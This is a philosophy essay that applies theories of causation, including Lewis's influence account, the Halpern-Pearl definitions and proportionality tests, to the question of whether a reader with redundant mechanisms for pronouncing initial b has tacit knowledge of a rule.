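Lewis's third theory considers how an effect happens as well as whether it happens. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and perhaps in a slightly different way. Lewis objects to counting this as a different shattering, which would make the actual one depend on Suzy's throw, because we don't normally think of events as so fragile. When he postponed a seminar talk from October to December, he thought he was moving the same event, not cancelling it and arranging another.

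So Lewis avoided the question of when a changed event becomes a different one. An alteration of an event is either that event happening a little differently or a similar event in its place, and the theory does not require us to say which. C influences E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too far from what actually happened, would have led to various alterations of E. Lewis compares this to wiggling one part of a machine and watching what else wiggles. C causes E if there is a chain of influence from C to E.

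We can apply this test to the reader by altering each mechanism's answer. In the race, altering a mechanism's answer changes the output only on the strings where that mechanism is faster, so M1 is a cause on 15 strings and M2 on the other 10. With trumping, altering M1's answer changes the output on all 25 strings, and altering M2's never does.

Lewis's notion of influence is especially useful for standing states, which can be altered as well as removed. In trumping, M1's state fails the but-for test, which considers only its removal. But if the state had linked initial b with /d/, the reader would have said /d/ for all 25 strings, so the state is a common cause of all 25 outputs. Altering the state in this way is very close to Davies's test of revision.

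To meet the demand, however, a state has to influence which sound the reader makes. A state that affected only the loudness or timing of the 25 sounds would influence them all in Lewis's sense, but it wouldn't explain why they fit the rule.

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, Influence, and Effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Pam presses a button that electrocutes Vic, and she is obviously a cause of the result even though altering her action would make no difference to what happens to him. Bob only watches, but his watching has influence because he could have played with a switchboard instead and changed the result, and yet it is not a cause. Lewis might reply that playing with a switchboard is too distant an alteration of watching. His theory is vague about how distant an alteration can be, and he hopes that our ordinary concept of causation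 is vague in the same place.

The reader can face Pam's problem if M2 corrects M1. Suppose M2 stays idle when M1 outputs /b/ and overrides any other output. The reader then says /b/ however we alter M1's state. Lewis discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist reads a man's brain and will take control of him unless he is going to do what she wants, but he is going to do it, so she does nothing.

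Lewis looks for a moment after the neuroscientist has decided not to intervene. The man's initial brain state influences his state at that moment, which influences what he does. The same solution works for the reader if M2 checks M1's answer at an early stage and then becomes inactive, but not if M2 can correct M1 up to the last moment. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample by Hall is stronger than Schaffer's because it lacks the stepwise influence that would let Lewis's theory give the right answer.

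Other philosophers doubt that trumping is a distinct phenomenon. Bernstein describes a safe that locks at midnight in response to the day's first lock command. One remote control sends a command at 6 a.m., and another sends one at noon. If the safe selects the 6 a.m. command when it arrives, that command disables the later one, which is early preemption. If the safe waits until midnight to check which command came first, both commands remain sufficient until then, which Bernstein treats as a form of overdetermination. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to classify trumping as preemption.

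On the at-least-one reading, the reader passes the test for tacit knowledge whichever side of this disagreement is right. If trumping is preemption, M1 is the common cause of all 25 outputs. If it is overdetermination and each overdetermining cause counts, M1 and M2 are both common causes.

The table shows how many of the 25 outputs M1 and M2 cause, in that order, on each theory. The counts hold if a backup stops early and M1 fails on five strings in the backup arrangement.

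| Arrangement | Simple theory | Chains | Quasi-dependence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 15, 10 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Backup | 0, 5 | 20, 5 | 20, 5 | 20, 5 |
| Race | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Trumping | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | 25, 0 |
| Overdetermination | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Depends on how the reader handles conflicts |

The last entry is open because the description of overdetermination doesn't specify what happens when the mechanisms disagree. If the reader falls silent or stammers whenever M1 and M2 produce different outputs, altering either output changes the reader's response, so both mechanisms are causes. But suppose each mechanism can only produce /b/ or nothing. Then the only way to alter M1's output is to remove it, which makes no difference because M2 still produces /b/. The same holds for M2, so neither mechanism has any influence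 and neither counts as a cause, as under the simple theory.

### Does each overdetermining cause count?

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that there are no real cases of overdetermination. Schaffer illustrates Bunzl's argument with two rocks that hit a window together. Each rock adds to the force of the impact, so if either had been missing, the window would have shattered slightly differently. If we individuate events finely enough, that would have been a different shattering. Both rocks are then necessary for the actual shattering, so they cause it jointly.

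Schaffer replies that the argument relies on the actual laws of nature, whereas two magic spells could overdetermine an effect without combining their forces. He also objects to treating events as so fragile, because almost anything nearby would then be a cause. A dog baying in the distance, for example, would be a cause of a murder because it makes a tiny difference to exactly how the murder happens.

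Bunzl's argument is also weak when applied to the reader, because the rule requires only that the reader say /b/, and neither M1 nor M2 is necessary for that. Together they might produce a slightly faster or firmer /b/ than either would alone, but that would make each necessary only for that exact utterance.

Others accept that overdetermination is possible but think it must be rare. Jaegwon Kim holds that two rocks could hit a window at the same moment only through a conspiracy or a coincidence. Schaffer answers that a single large rock can overdetermine the breaking, if its eastern and western halves would each have been enough to break the window. Engineers also build in redundancy, as when ten columns support a roof that five could hold up. Two mechanisms for initial b would not have to be a coincidence either, since a reader could acquire both by practising on the same words.

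Schaffer also argues that each overdetermining cause is a cause in its own right, a view he calls individualism. The opposing view, collectivism, is that the causes produce the effect only together. One of Schaffer's arguments for individualism is that each throw does everything we expect of a cause, because someone who knows about it can predict and explain the shattering, and a judge would hold its thrower responsible. D. H. Mellor had defended collectivism by arguing that an overdetermining cause does not make its effect more probable, since the other cause already guarantees it. Schaffer replies that preempting causes may not make their effects more probable either. If a vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a stronger vandal from throwing, the window is less likely to break, but if it does break, the weak vandal broke it.

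He also points out that an unbroken process leads from each throw to the shattering, and that philosophers with otherwise different theories use such processes to identify the cause in cases of preemption. By this standard M1 and M2 are both causes, because each has a complete process from letter to sound. But trumping makes the argument less secure, because on Schaffer's own account Morgana's spell runs its full course and still isn't a cause.

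His third argument is that collectivists can't explain where the combined power of two rocks comes from if neither rock does anything individually. His fourth is about how people describe the cases. We tend to count each shot as a cause when we are told about nine riflemen, but to count the squad when we are told about one firing squad. Schaffer thinks individualists can explain this difference, since people often leave out causes that are not the topic of conversation. He sees no similar explanation for collectivists.

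The example most relevant to tacit knowledge comes from Louis Loeb. A man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to him. Remembering the name requires that his earlier knowledge cause his present knowledge, but the whisper alone would have given him that knowledge. Loeb and Schaffer agree that the man still remembers, so his earlier knowledge must count as a cause. It would be just as odd to deny that M1 contributes to the reader's grasp of the rule because M2 was also operating.

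Lewis would judge theories of causation on cases of preemption, where people have firm opinions, and not on cases of overdetermination. He thinks that the two events that overdetermine an effect have an equal claim to be its causes, but that it is unclear whether we should say both are or neither is. In *Indeterminacy in Causation*, Swanson argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another. If overdetermination is such a case, it may also be indeterminate whether the reader with two mechanisms meets the common-cause demand.

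That would be an awkward result for Evans and Davies. It may be unclear whether to call M1 a cause, but it isn't similarly unclear whether the reader has a general grasp of how to pronounce initial b. Without M2, M1 would be enough for tacit knowledge, and adding M2 doesn't remove that knowledge. Those who want to keep the demand thus have a good reason to side with Schaffer, at least about standing states that carry information about a rule.

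But individualism does not help when one mechanism causes some of the outputs and another causes the rest. In the race, or with a backup that is sometimes needed, no single state causes all 25 outputs.

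## Applying the Halpern-Pearl definitions

Lewis's theories leave it open whether two overdetermining mechanisms are both causes. If we have structural equations for a reader and a definition of causation, we can calculate which mechanism causes which outputs. Halpern and Pearl published the best-known definition in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced its central condition. The two definitions agree about backups and races but disagree about overdetermination.

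Both definitions apply the but-for test under a contingency, meaning that we fix the values of some other variables before running the test. When M1 and M2 both run, M1 fails the ordinary test only because M2 would have produced the sound anyway. If we set M2 to missing, the sound depends on M1. But some contingencies would make almost anything a cause, so the definitions have to restrict which ones are allowed.

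### The 2005 definition

Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome, such as O = 1. The formula [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if we set X to x′. We divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z includes X and the variables through which X might produce the outcome, and W includes all the others. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

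- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true.
- **AC2.** For some choice of Z and W and some values x′ and w′:
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for actual values
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w′. AC2(b) rules out contingencies that would change the outcome by themselves. It requires that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs whether we make all or only some of the changes to W, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

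The rule about Z excludes Billy, whose rock arrives after Suzy's has broken the bottle. His throw satisfies AC2(a), because the shattering would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. But his rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails AC2(b).

The rule about W deals with an example from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. If B had shot and C hadn't, the death would have depended on A's action. But if we change only what C does, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's action is not a cause. In an earlier version of the definition, from 2001, AC2(b) didn't cover partial changes to W, so A's action counted as a cause.

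AC3 is the minimality condition. If lighting a match causes a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would also pass AC1 and AC2, and AC3 removes the sneeze.

### The 2015 definition

Halpern keeps AC1 and AC3 but allows only contingencies that freeze variables at their actual values. AC2 becomes:

- **AC2 (2015).** For some set W of variables with actual values w, and some x′: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

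This makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because freezing variables at their actual values changes nothing, and the outcome still occurs when X has its actual value. The motivation is that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to something that actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

Halpern and Pearl had considered this restriction in 2005 and rejected it. They thought some causes show up only when we set other variables to values other than their actual ones. In their example, two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. To see that the fire depends on one match, we have to suppose that the other was never lit.

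Halpern accepts that neither match alone is a cause on the 2015 definition. The cause is the two matches together, and each match is part of it. He remarks that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause on this definition. He also proves that anything that passes the ordinary but-for test is a cause on both the 2005 and 2015 definitions, and that every part of a cause on the 2015 definition is a cause on the 2005 definition.

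### Overdetermination step by step

When both mechanisms run on every string, the equations are R1 = P1, R2 = P2 and O = max(R1, R2), and all five variables are 1. We want to know whether M1's standing state, P1 = 1, is a cause of O = 1.

On the 2005 definition, suppose W contains only P2 and the contingency is P2 = 0. AC1 holds because P1 and O are both 1. AC2(a) holds because if we also set P1 to 0, R1 and R2 are both 0, so O is 0. AC2(b) holds because if we return P1 to 1, R1 is 1, so O is 1 whether P2 is 0 or 1, and it remains 1 if we restore R1, R2 or both to their actual value of 1. AC3 holds because P1 = 1 is a single conjunct, and so minimal. M1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is M2. The pair is not a further cause, because it isn't minimal.

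On the 2015 definition, we first set P1 to 0. R2 is still 1, so O is still 1. Every variable we could freeze at its actual value has the value 1, and freezing it can't make O 0. M1 is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is M2. But if we set both P1 and P2 to 0, O is 0 without any freezing. Neither change is enough alone, so the pair is minimal. M1 and M2 together are the cause of the sound, and each is part of that cause.

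When both mechanisms are needed, so that O = min(R1, R2), each passes the but-for test and is a cause on both definitions. The pair fails AC3. Unlike the 2005 definition, the 2015 definition distinguishes this case from overdetermination, which Halpern sees as a possible advantage. But its result is strange if we are counting states, because two mechanisms that could each produce the output alone make up one cause, while two that can produce it only together are two causes.

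### Backup step by step

In the backup arrangement, R1 = min(P1, 1 − F), R2 = min(P2, 1 − R1) and O = max(R1, R2). On a string where M1 works, F and R2 are 0 and the other variables are 1.

The 2015 definition lets us freeze R2 at 0. If we then set P1 to 0, R1 becomes 0, M2 stays idle, and O is 0, so M1 is a cause. M2 is not a cause by itself, because it wasn't running, and if we set P2 to 0, M1 still produces the sound whatever we freeze. M2 is not part of a larger cause either, because silencing the reader would require changing P1 or R1, and with R2 frozen either change is enough without P2.

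On the 2005 definition, M1 is a cause under the contingency P2 = 0, because with M2 missing, the reader says /b/ if M1 is in place and nothing if it isn't. M2 is not a cause. To make the sound depend on M2, we have to suppose that M1 is missing, and M2 then passes AC2(a). But R2 was actually 0, and if we restore that value while M1 is missing, the reader says nothing even though M2 is in place, so AC2(b) fails. Moving R2 into W doesn't help, because P2 can affect the sound only through R2.

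On a string where M1 fails, R1 is 0 and R2 is 1, so M2 passes the but-for test. M1 is in place but contributes nothing, like the gun that B never fires.

These calculations work even if M2, the backup, can take over at the last moment. Lewis's chains of dependence fail in that case, but under the 2015 definition we can still hold M2 idle, and the sound then depends on M1.

### All 25 strings

The definitions apply to one occasion at a time, so we repeat the calculation for each string. We treat the race case like the backup case, except that we freeze D2, whose actual value indicates that M2's answer did not set the output. The table gives the number of outputs that M1 causes, followed by the number that M2 causes. For trumping, we calculated these numbers with the equations from the original description, where each mechanism is either in place or missing.

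| Arrangement | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 25, 25 | The pair causes 25 |
| Both needed | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Division of labour | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Backup, M1 never fails | 25, 0 | 25, 0 |
| Backup, M1 fails on 5 strings | 20, 5 | 20, 5 |
| Race | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |
| Trumping | 25, 25 | The pair causes 25 |
| General mechanism with a table of 20 entries | 25, 20 | M1 causes 5, the pair causes 20 |

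The next table shows whether each arrangement meets the demand for a common cause. It leaves out the some-state-each reading because every arrangement passes it, and so does List. The 2015 columns count only whole causes and assume for now that a pair may count as one state.

| Arrangement | At least one, 2005 | Exactly one, 2005 | At least one, 2015 | Exactly one, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
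| Both needed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Division of labour | No | No | No | No |
| Backup, M1 never fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup, M1 fails on 5 strings | No | No | No | No |
| Race | No | No | No | No |
| Trumping | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| General mechanism with a table of 20 entries | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a problem for anyone who counts only whole causes. M1 runs on all 25 strings and always gives the right answer. But the whole cause is M1 together with the table on the 20 strings that have table entries, and M1 alone on the other five, so no whole cause is common to all 25. A reader who knew the rule and then memorized 20 of the strings would stop meeting the demand for a common cause.

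We can avoid this by counting parts of causes. M1 is the whole cause of five outputs and part of the cause of the other 20, so it contributes to all 25. If we count parts in every row, the 2015 definition gives the same results as the 2005 definition. Counting parts also fits the wording of the demand, which is for a state that *figures in* the explanation of each output and need not be the whole explanation.

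Even with the Halpern-Pearl definitions, a causal criterion must still be restricted to states that carry information about the rule. Causation isn't transitive under these definitions, but if M2 runs only when it receives M1's error signal, M1 is still a cause of M2's output. Without M1 there would be no signal and therefore no output, so M1 passes the but-for test.

### Why a look-up table fails and a redundant pair passes

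AC3 addresses the worry that if Lewis's larger event can be a common cause, List's whole table can be one too. If each entry has its own variable, removing the entry for *bad* is enough to stop List from producing an output for that string, so the other 24 entries are as irrelevant as the sneeze. A different single entry causes each output, so the whole table is not a common cause.

M1 and M2 pass the same test when they overdetermine the sound. Under the 2015 definition, the cause must include both mechanisms, because removing only one leaves the sound in place. The same pair is the cause for every string. Two complete look-up tables would fail the test, even though removing them has the same effects as removing two general mechanisms, because the two entries for *bad* would cause the response to *bad*, while the two entries for *beg* would cause the response to *beg*.

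This result depends on how finely we describe the reader. If a single variable represents List's whole table, that variable passes the but-for test for all 25 strings. AC3 removes unnecessary variables, but it can't split a single variable into parts. So we need to check whether the result holds when we represent the parts with separate variables.

When we divide a general mechanism into parts, each part can still contribute to every output. Suppose M1 has one component that recognizes the letter and another that selects the sound. Both are needed for all 25 strings, so each contributes to all 25 outputs. When we divide List's table into entries, no entry contributes to more than one output.

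We also have to be careful if we make the variable for the string endogenous and leave out any variable for which entry List consults. Suppose List is looking at *bad*. Under the contingency that it is looking at *beg*, its saying /b/ would depend on the entry for *beg*. With that entry in place, List says /b/ whichever of the two strings it sees, so AC2(b) holds too. On the 2005 definition, the entry for *beg* is therefore a cause of List's response to *bad*, and every entry is a cause of every output. On the 2015 definition, the entry for *beg* is part of a cause, together with the fact that the string was *bad*.

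That would make List a model case of tacit knowledge. The mistake is to let the string vary when the demand concerns the response to a given string. Making the string exogenous prevents this. So does adding a variable for whether List consults each entry, since we can then hold fixed that List didn't consult the entry for *beg*.

### When timing decides the verdict

On both definitions, M1 is a cause of 15 outputs in the race and M2 is a cause of the other 10. Neither mechanism is even part of a cause on the strings where it loses. The reader therefore fails the demand under the at-least-one reading, although each mechanism runs on all 25 strings and could have handled every one alone.

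A small change in speed could determine whether the reader meets the demand for a common cause. Suppose M1 and M2 at first finish together on every string. Both then contribute to all 25 outputs, and the reader meets the demand. Now suppose M2 becomes a few milliseconds slower on 15 strings and M1 becomes a few milliseconds slower on the rest. The reader still makes the same sounds, and neither mechanism has lost any information about how to pronounce initial b, but the 25 outputs no longer have a common cause.

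The winner could also change from day to day. If M1 won every race on Monday but M2 won a few on Tuesday, M1 would be the common cause of Monday's outputs, and Tuesday's would have no common cause. Requiring a common cause for tacit knowledge would then imply that the reader knew the rule on Monday but not on Tuesday, which is hard to believe.

Davies's wording doesn't settle the matter. He requires a component that operates as a causal common factor in all the transitions. M1 operates in all 25, but in 10 of them its answer comes too late to be a causal factor.

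### How the choice of variables matters

Both definitions make causation relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl approve of this because it turns disputes about causes into disputes about which model best represents the situation. They illustrate this with trumping. On the 2005 definition, both orders are causes of the advance in the simplest model of the major and the sergeant. But if we add a variable for the sergeant's effective order, which is blank whenever the major gives an order, only the major's order is a cause.

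The same change is possible for the reader. Let E2 be M2's effective answer:

E2 = A2 if A1 is 0, and E2 = 0 otherwise

O = A1 if A1 is not 0, and O = E2 otherwise

When both mechanisms answer /b/, E2 is 0. If we hold E2 at 0 and remove M1, the reader says nothing, so M1 is a cause under both definitions. M2 is not a cause, because the sound would depend on M2 only if E2 had a value other than 0.

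Halpern and Pearl add that a corporal receiving the two orders might first check whether they conflict and, if they don't, listen only to the sergeant, which would make the sergeant the cause. They argue that the three answers reflect an ambiguity in the story, since each model describes a different way of paying attention. If so, studying how a given reader combines the answers should show which model is right for that reader.

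The result also depends on which values the variables can take. If the model omits E2 and each mechanism is either in place or missing, the 2015 definition counts the two mechanisms together as the cause in the trumping case. Suppose P1 can also take a third value, on which M1 is in place but links initial b with /d/. Setting P1 to this value would change the sound, so M1 passes the but-for test. M1 is then a cause by itself, and M2 is no longer part of any cause, although nothing about the actual reader has changed.

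Dyrkolbotn objects to this kind of result using a case in which Jane gives a victim half a dose of poison and Julie gives a whole one. On the 2015 definition, Jane is part of the cause of death if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given none. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on what else Julie might have done.

In these models of trumping, some mechanism or pair of mechanisms is always a common cause, so the choice affects only which one. In the race, the choice determines whether there is a common cause at all. If we leave out D1 and D2, the race has the same equations as overdetermination, and both mechanisms contribute to all 25 outputs.

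Treating something as background can also remove a cause. Halpern and Pearl discuss a fielder who catches a ball that was heading for a window with a solid wall in front of it. The catch is a cause of the window staying unbroken if the model allows for the wall's absence, but not if the wall is a fixed part of the background. Similarly, suppose both mechanisms run on every string and we make P2 and R2 exogenous, which fixes both M2's presence and its operation. M1 is then not even part of a cause, since the reader would still say /b/ without it.

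Halpern shows that adding variables to a model can turn part of a cause into a cause. In the reader's case, we could add one variable for M1 producing the sound alone, one for M2 producing it alone, and one for both producing it together. When both run, the two "alone" variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove M1, the third variable also becomes 0 and there is no sound, so M1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is M2. If we instead add only the variable for M2 acting alone, M1 is the sole cause. Halpern defends such results by arguing that our choice of variables reflects what we care about.

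That defence is less convincing for tacit knowledge. An investigator may care more about M1 than M2, but this shouldn't affect what the reader knows. We need some limit on which variables a model may include.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that if we keep adding variables to a model and the answer to whether one event caused another eventually stops changing, we have a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. They expect the answer to change mainly when new variables add a new path between cause and effect, as the variables for the two rocks do. Dividing M1's work into more stages, for example, only lengthens an existing path. However, *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs a series of models, each an extension of the last, in which the answer alternates forever.

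A better limit is Hitchcock's requirement that the values of different variables correspond to distinct events. M2's producing the sound alone isn't distinct from M2's running, because it consists of M2 running while M1 does not. Halpern and Pearl make a related point about a train that can reach its destination by either of two tracks. They say separate variables for the tracks make sense if we want to allow for one track failing independently of the other.

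By this standard, E2 belongs in the model of a reader if and only if the reader has a separate stage that can block M2's answer. The variables for the race also have a physical basis, since an answer's arrival is a separate event that follows the start of the mechanism and could be prevented. Choosing a cruder model is therefore not enough to make the race meet the demand.

### Andreas and Günther's alternative

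In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) start from what a cause produces, whereas the but-for test starts from what would happen without it. They keep all the equations but delete enough information about what actually happened to leave it open whether the effect occurs. They then add the candidate cause and check whether the equations guarantee the effect. The equations must still guarantee it when we set any of the other variables to their actual values, so that a cause can't produce its effect through events that never took place.

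When M1 and M2 overdetermine the sound, we delete all the values, so O might be 0 or 1. If we then set P1 to 1, R1 and O are also 1, whatever M2 does. M1 is therefore a cause, and we don't have to suppose that M2 is missing. The same is true of M2. Andreas and Günther extend the definition to sets of events, which makes the pair a cause as well. They find it reasonable to say that two soldiers who each fire a fatal shot are both causes of a prisoner's death, and that the two shots together are also a cause.

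On this account, a reader with two overdetermining mechanisms meets the demand if it requires at least one common cause, but not if it requires exactly one, because M1, M2 and the pair are all common causes. List's whole table is still excluded as a common cause, because every subset of a set that counts as a cause must itself be able to produce the effect, and the entry for *beg* can't produce the response to *bad*.

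Andreas and Günther argue that contingencies are a poor way to handle redundancy because they also make switches count as causes. If someone sends a train down the right-hand track when either track would have taken it to the station, the choice of track doesn't cause the arrival. But if we hold fixed that the train didn't use the left-hand track, the arrival depends on the switch. The switch is then a cause under both the 2005 and the 2015 definitions, at least when the model has a variable for each track.

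A reader could have such a switch, permanently set to send every string to M1 even though M2 would have produced the same outputs. On both definitions, the setting of the switch is a common cause of all 25 outputs. Andreas and Günther exclude it by adding the condition that a cause's absence could not also produce the effect. Excluding it makes little difference for tacit knowledge, because a switch that only chooses between mechanisms carries no information about how to pronounce b.

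They acknowledge that their account can't distinguish overdetermination from a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The equations for the two cases have the same form, so if each overdetermining mechanism counts as a cause, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival. The 2005 definition has the same result. A mechanism that would correct errors M1 never makes could likewise count as a common cause of all 25 outputs, unless the model includes a variable showing that the mechanism never acted.

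The alternative account makes no difference for the race, however. When M1 finishes first on a string, M2 could produce the sound only if its answer arrived in time, and it didn't. M1 is again a cause of 15 outputs and M2 of 10, so this reader has no common cause under any of the three definitions.

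## Deciding whether two mechanisms count as one state

The conclusion that the race has no common cause assumes that M1 and M2 are two states. If they were one state, it would be a common cause of all the sounds, and the reader would meet the demand. Evans didn't explain how to count states. As Wright pointed out, when Evans requires 20 neural states and not 100, it isn't clear what makes them the same or distinct.

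Wright's criticism of Evans also depends on the missing account of when two mechanisms count as one state. He argued that if the aim is only to capture causal structure, we could keep the list of 100 axioms and add a separate claim that a single neural state helps to explain a speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. The word "single" is no clearer in this claim than in Evans's.

Evans expected neurophysiology to settle such questions. Wright thought Evans had this backwards, because we would use evidence about learning and loss to choose a neurophysiological theory. When two mechanisms are redundant, that evidence can suggest a single state. A reader who acquires M1 and M2 through the same practice learns all 25 strings together, and loses them together if an illness destroys both mechanisms at once.

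There are at least four ways to count states. We could count physical parts, or treat the sum of M1 and M2 as one state. We could treat "M1 or M2 is in place" as describing one state, a disjunction. Or we could look for a higher-level state that M1 and M2 each realize, as cash and a bank balance can each realize the state of being able to pay. A good method would count a redundant pair as one state without also counting the entries in List's look-up table as one state.

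### Physical parts

If we count states by physical part, M1 and M2 are two states because they are different parts of the reader, and List's 25 entries are 25 states. Counting this way correctly excludes the table, but it doesn't help with the case of the reader in the race.

It also isn't clear how large a part should be. If M1 has one stage that recognizes the letter and another that selects the sound, each stage is a common cause of all 25 outputs. On the exactly-one reading, even Syst would then fail the demand, because each of its ordinary mechanisms has at least two stages. Dividing the stages further produces more common causes. Larger regions of the brain are also physical parts, including the region that contains both M1 and M2 and the region that contains List's whole table.

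Some systems have no obvious parts to count. In a distributed network, the connections between many simple units jointly store what the network has learned, and each connection contributes to many different responses. A critic objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion puts these networks in the same class as look-up tables. That could happen because a distributed network, like a table, may have no separate component for initial b. But the table stores each response separately, while the network stores them all in the same connections.

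The critic proposed a modified version of Davies's condition, causal systematicity, that fits the idea that a single physical basis can support several dispositions. One set of connections might then be the basis for all 15 letter-sound rules. The critic also suggested that a tacit rule might be psychologically real without causing anything.

This amendment helps when one physical state serves many rules, but the reader with M1 and M2 has two physical states for one rule, so that case needs a different solution.

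### Sums and disjunctions

A sum has its members as parts in the ordinary sense. Yablo's example in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* is the Second World War, which has the Battle of the Bulge as a part. The sum of M1 and M2 covers all 25 strings, but so does the sum of List's entries. Halpern's minimality condition excludes the sum of List's entries, but it also excludes the sum of M1 and M2 in the race, because the losing mechanism contributes nothing.

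So minimality leaves us with the sum only when both mechanisms contribute to every sound. In that case, if each overdetermining cause counts as a cause, M1 is already a common cause by itself, so the at-least-one reading doesn't need a sum.

The disjunction is true as long as at least one of the mechanisms is in place. It passes the but-for test on all 25 strings in the race, since a reader with neither mechanism would say nothing. The disjunction of List's 25 entries also passes, since List would say nothing if none of them were in place. The but-for test alone therefore gives us no reason to accept one disjunction and reject the other.

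### Causes in proportion to their effects

Yablo offers a stricter test, which he developed in reply to the argument that pain can't cause wincing because the underlying brain state already guarantees the wince. He holds that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning that nothing less would have been enough and nothing more was necessary. If someone would still have winced had a different brain state realized the pain, the actual brain state includes unnecessary detail, and the pain is a better candidate for the cause.

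To make this precise, Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must meet two conditions:

- No part of the cause screens it off from the effect.
- The cause screens off anything of which it is a part.

"Part" has a broad sense here. A weaker condition is part of a stronger one, as being red is part of being crimson.

The test solves the problem of the two stages. Without the sound selector, Syst would say nothing, so the letter recognizer alone is too little to be the cause. The same goes for the selector. Since neither stage screens off Syst's whole mechanism, the whole mechanism isn't too much. If we hold the rest of Syst fixed, the whole mechanism is the only proportional cause.

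We do have to hold the other conditions fixed. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, discusses Sophie, a pigeon who pecks at all and only red objects. Redness alone isn't enough to make her peck, because she must also be able to move. Jäger accepts that a fully proportional cause includes all such requirements, and treats redness as one contributing part of it. The common cause we demand is likewise a contributing cause, since a reader must also be awake and have a working voice.

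List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn proportionality into a test of whether one property makes a difference to another. (The philosopher Christian List has nothing to do with the imaginary reader.) F makes a difference to G if and only if:

- (i) every relevantly similar situation with F also has G, and
- (ii) every relevantly similar situation without F lacks G.

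Suppose the pigeon pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red meets both conditions, but its being crimson fails condition (ii), because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

To apply the two conditions to the reader, we let the relevantly similar situations include every combination of present and missing mechanisms, while keeping the string and any fault in M1 the same. The table shows how many of the 25 sounds each candidate makes a difference to. In the top row, M1 and M2 stand for the two stages of one mechanism. In the bottom row, the sum and the disjunction are taken over all 25 entries.

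| Arrangement | M1, M2 separately | Sum | Disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0, 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Overdetermination | 0, 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Race | 0, 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Trumping | 0, 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Backup, M1 never fails | 0, 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Backup, M1 fails on 5 strings | 0, 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Division of labour | 15, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| General mechanism with a table of 20 entries | 5, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| List's table | 1 for each entry | 0 | 0 |

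If either mechanism could produce all 25 sounds alone, the disjunction (having at least one mechanism) makes a difference to all 25. The sum (having both) doesn't, because the reader would still say /b/ with only one of them.

Neither the disjunction nor the conjunction of List's entries meets both conditions. Having at least one entry isn't enough for List to pronounce *bad*, because that entry might be the one for *beg*. Having all 25 entries is enough, but more than List needs, because List could pronounce *bad* without the entry for *beg*. So the two conditions, unlike the but-for test, give us a reason to accept the disjunction of M1 and M2 and reject both combinations of List's entries.

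But if we accepted only difference-makers as causes, a reader who memorized 20 of the strings would again lose knowledge of the rule, since M1 would make a difference to only five sounds and the disjunction to the other 20. We can avoid this by using the conditions to add the disjunction to the list of causes without removing M1. M1 is then still a common cause for that reader, and the disjunction is a common cause in the race.

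List and Menzies set preemption and overdetermination aside, as does Jäger, so applying their conditions to M1 and M2 goes beyond what they defend. List and Menzies do explain why their cases differ from overdetermination. Either of two riflemen could fire without the other, but a target can't be crimson without being red. The reader's M1 and M2 are independent of each other, as the riflemen are, but M1 can't be in place without making the disjunction true, so comparing M1 with the disjunction is like comparing crimson with red.

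### Higher-level states

List and Menzies are more interested in states that have their own place in an explanation, such as intentions, than in disjunctions, which might seem to be only lists of alternatives. They discuss experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. It relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing can have the same average.

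According to List and Menzies, the monkey's intention makes a difference to its reaching, but the exact pattern of firing does not. If that pattern had been absent, a slightly different pattern would have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. They call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

Let H be the state of having at least one general mechanism for initial b, where a general mechanism is one that can handle all 25 strings alone. In the race, H makes a difference to every sound, but M1 doesn't, because M2 would still realize H without M1.

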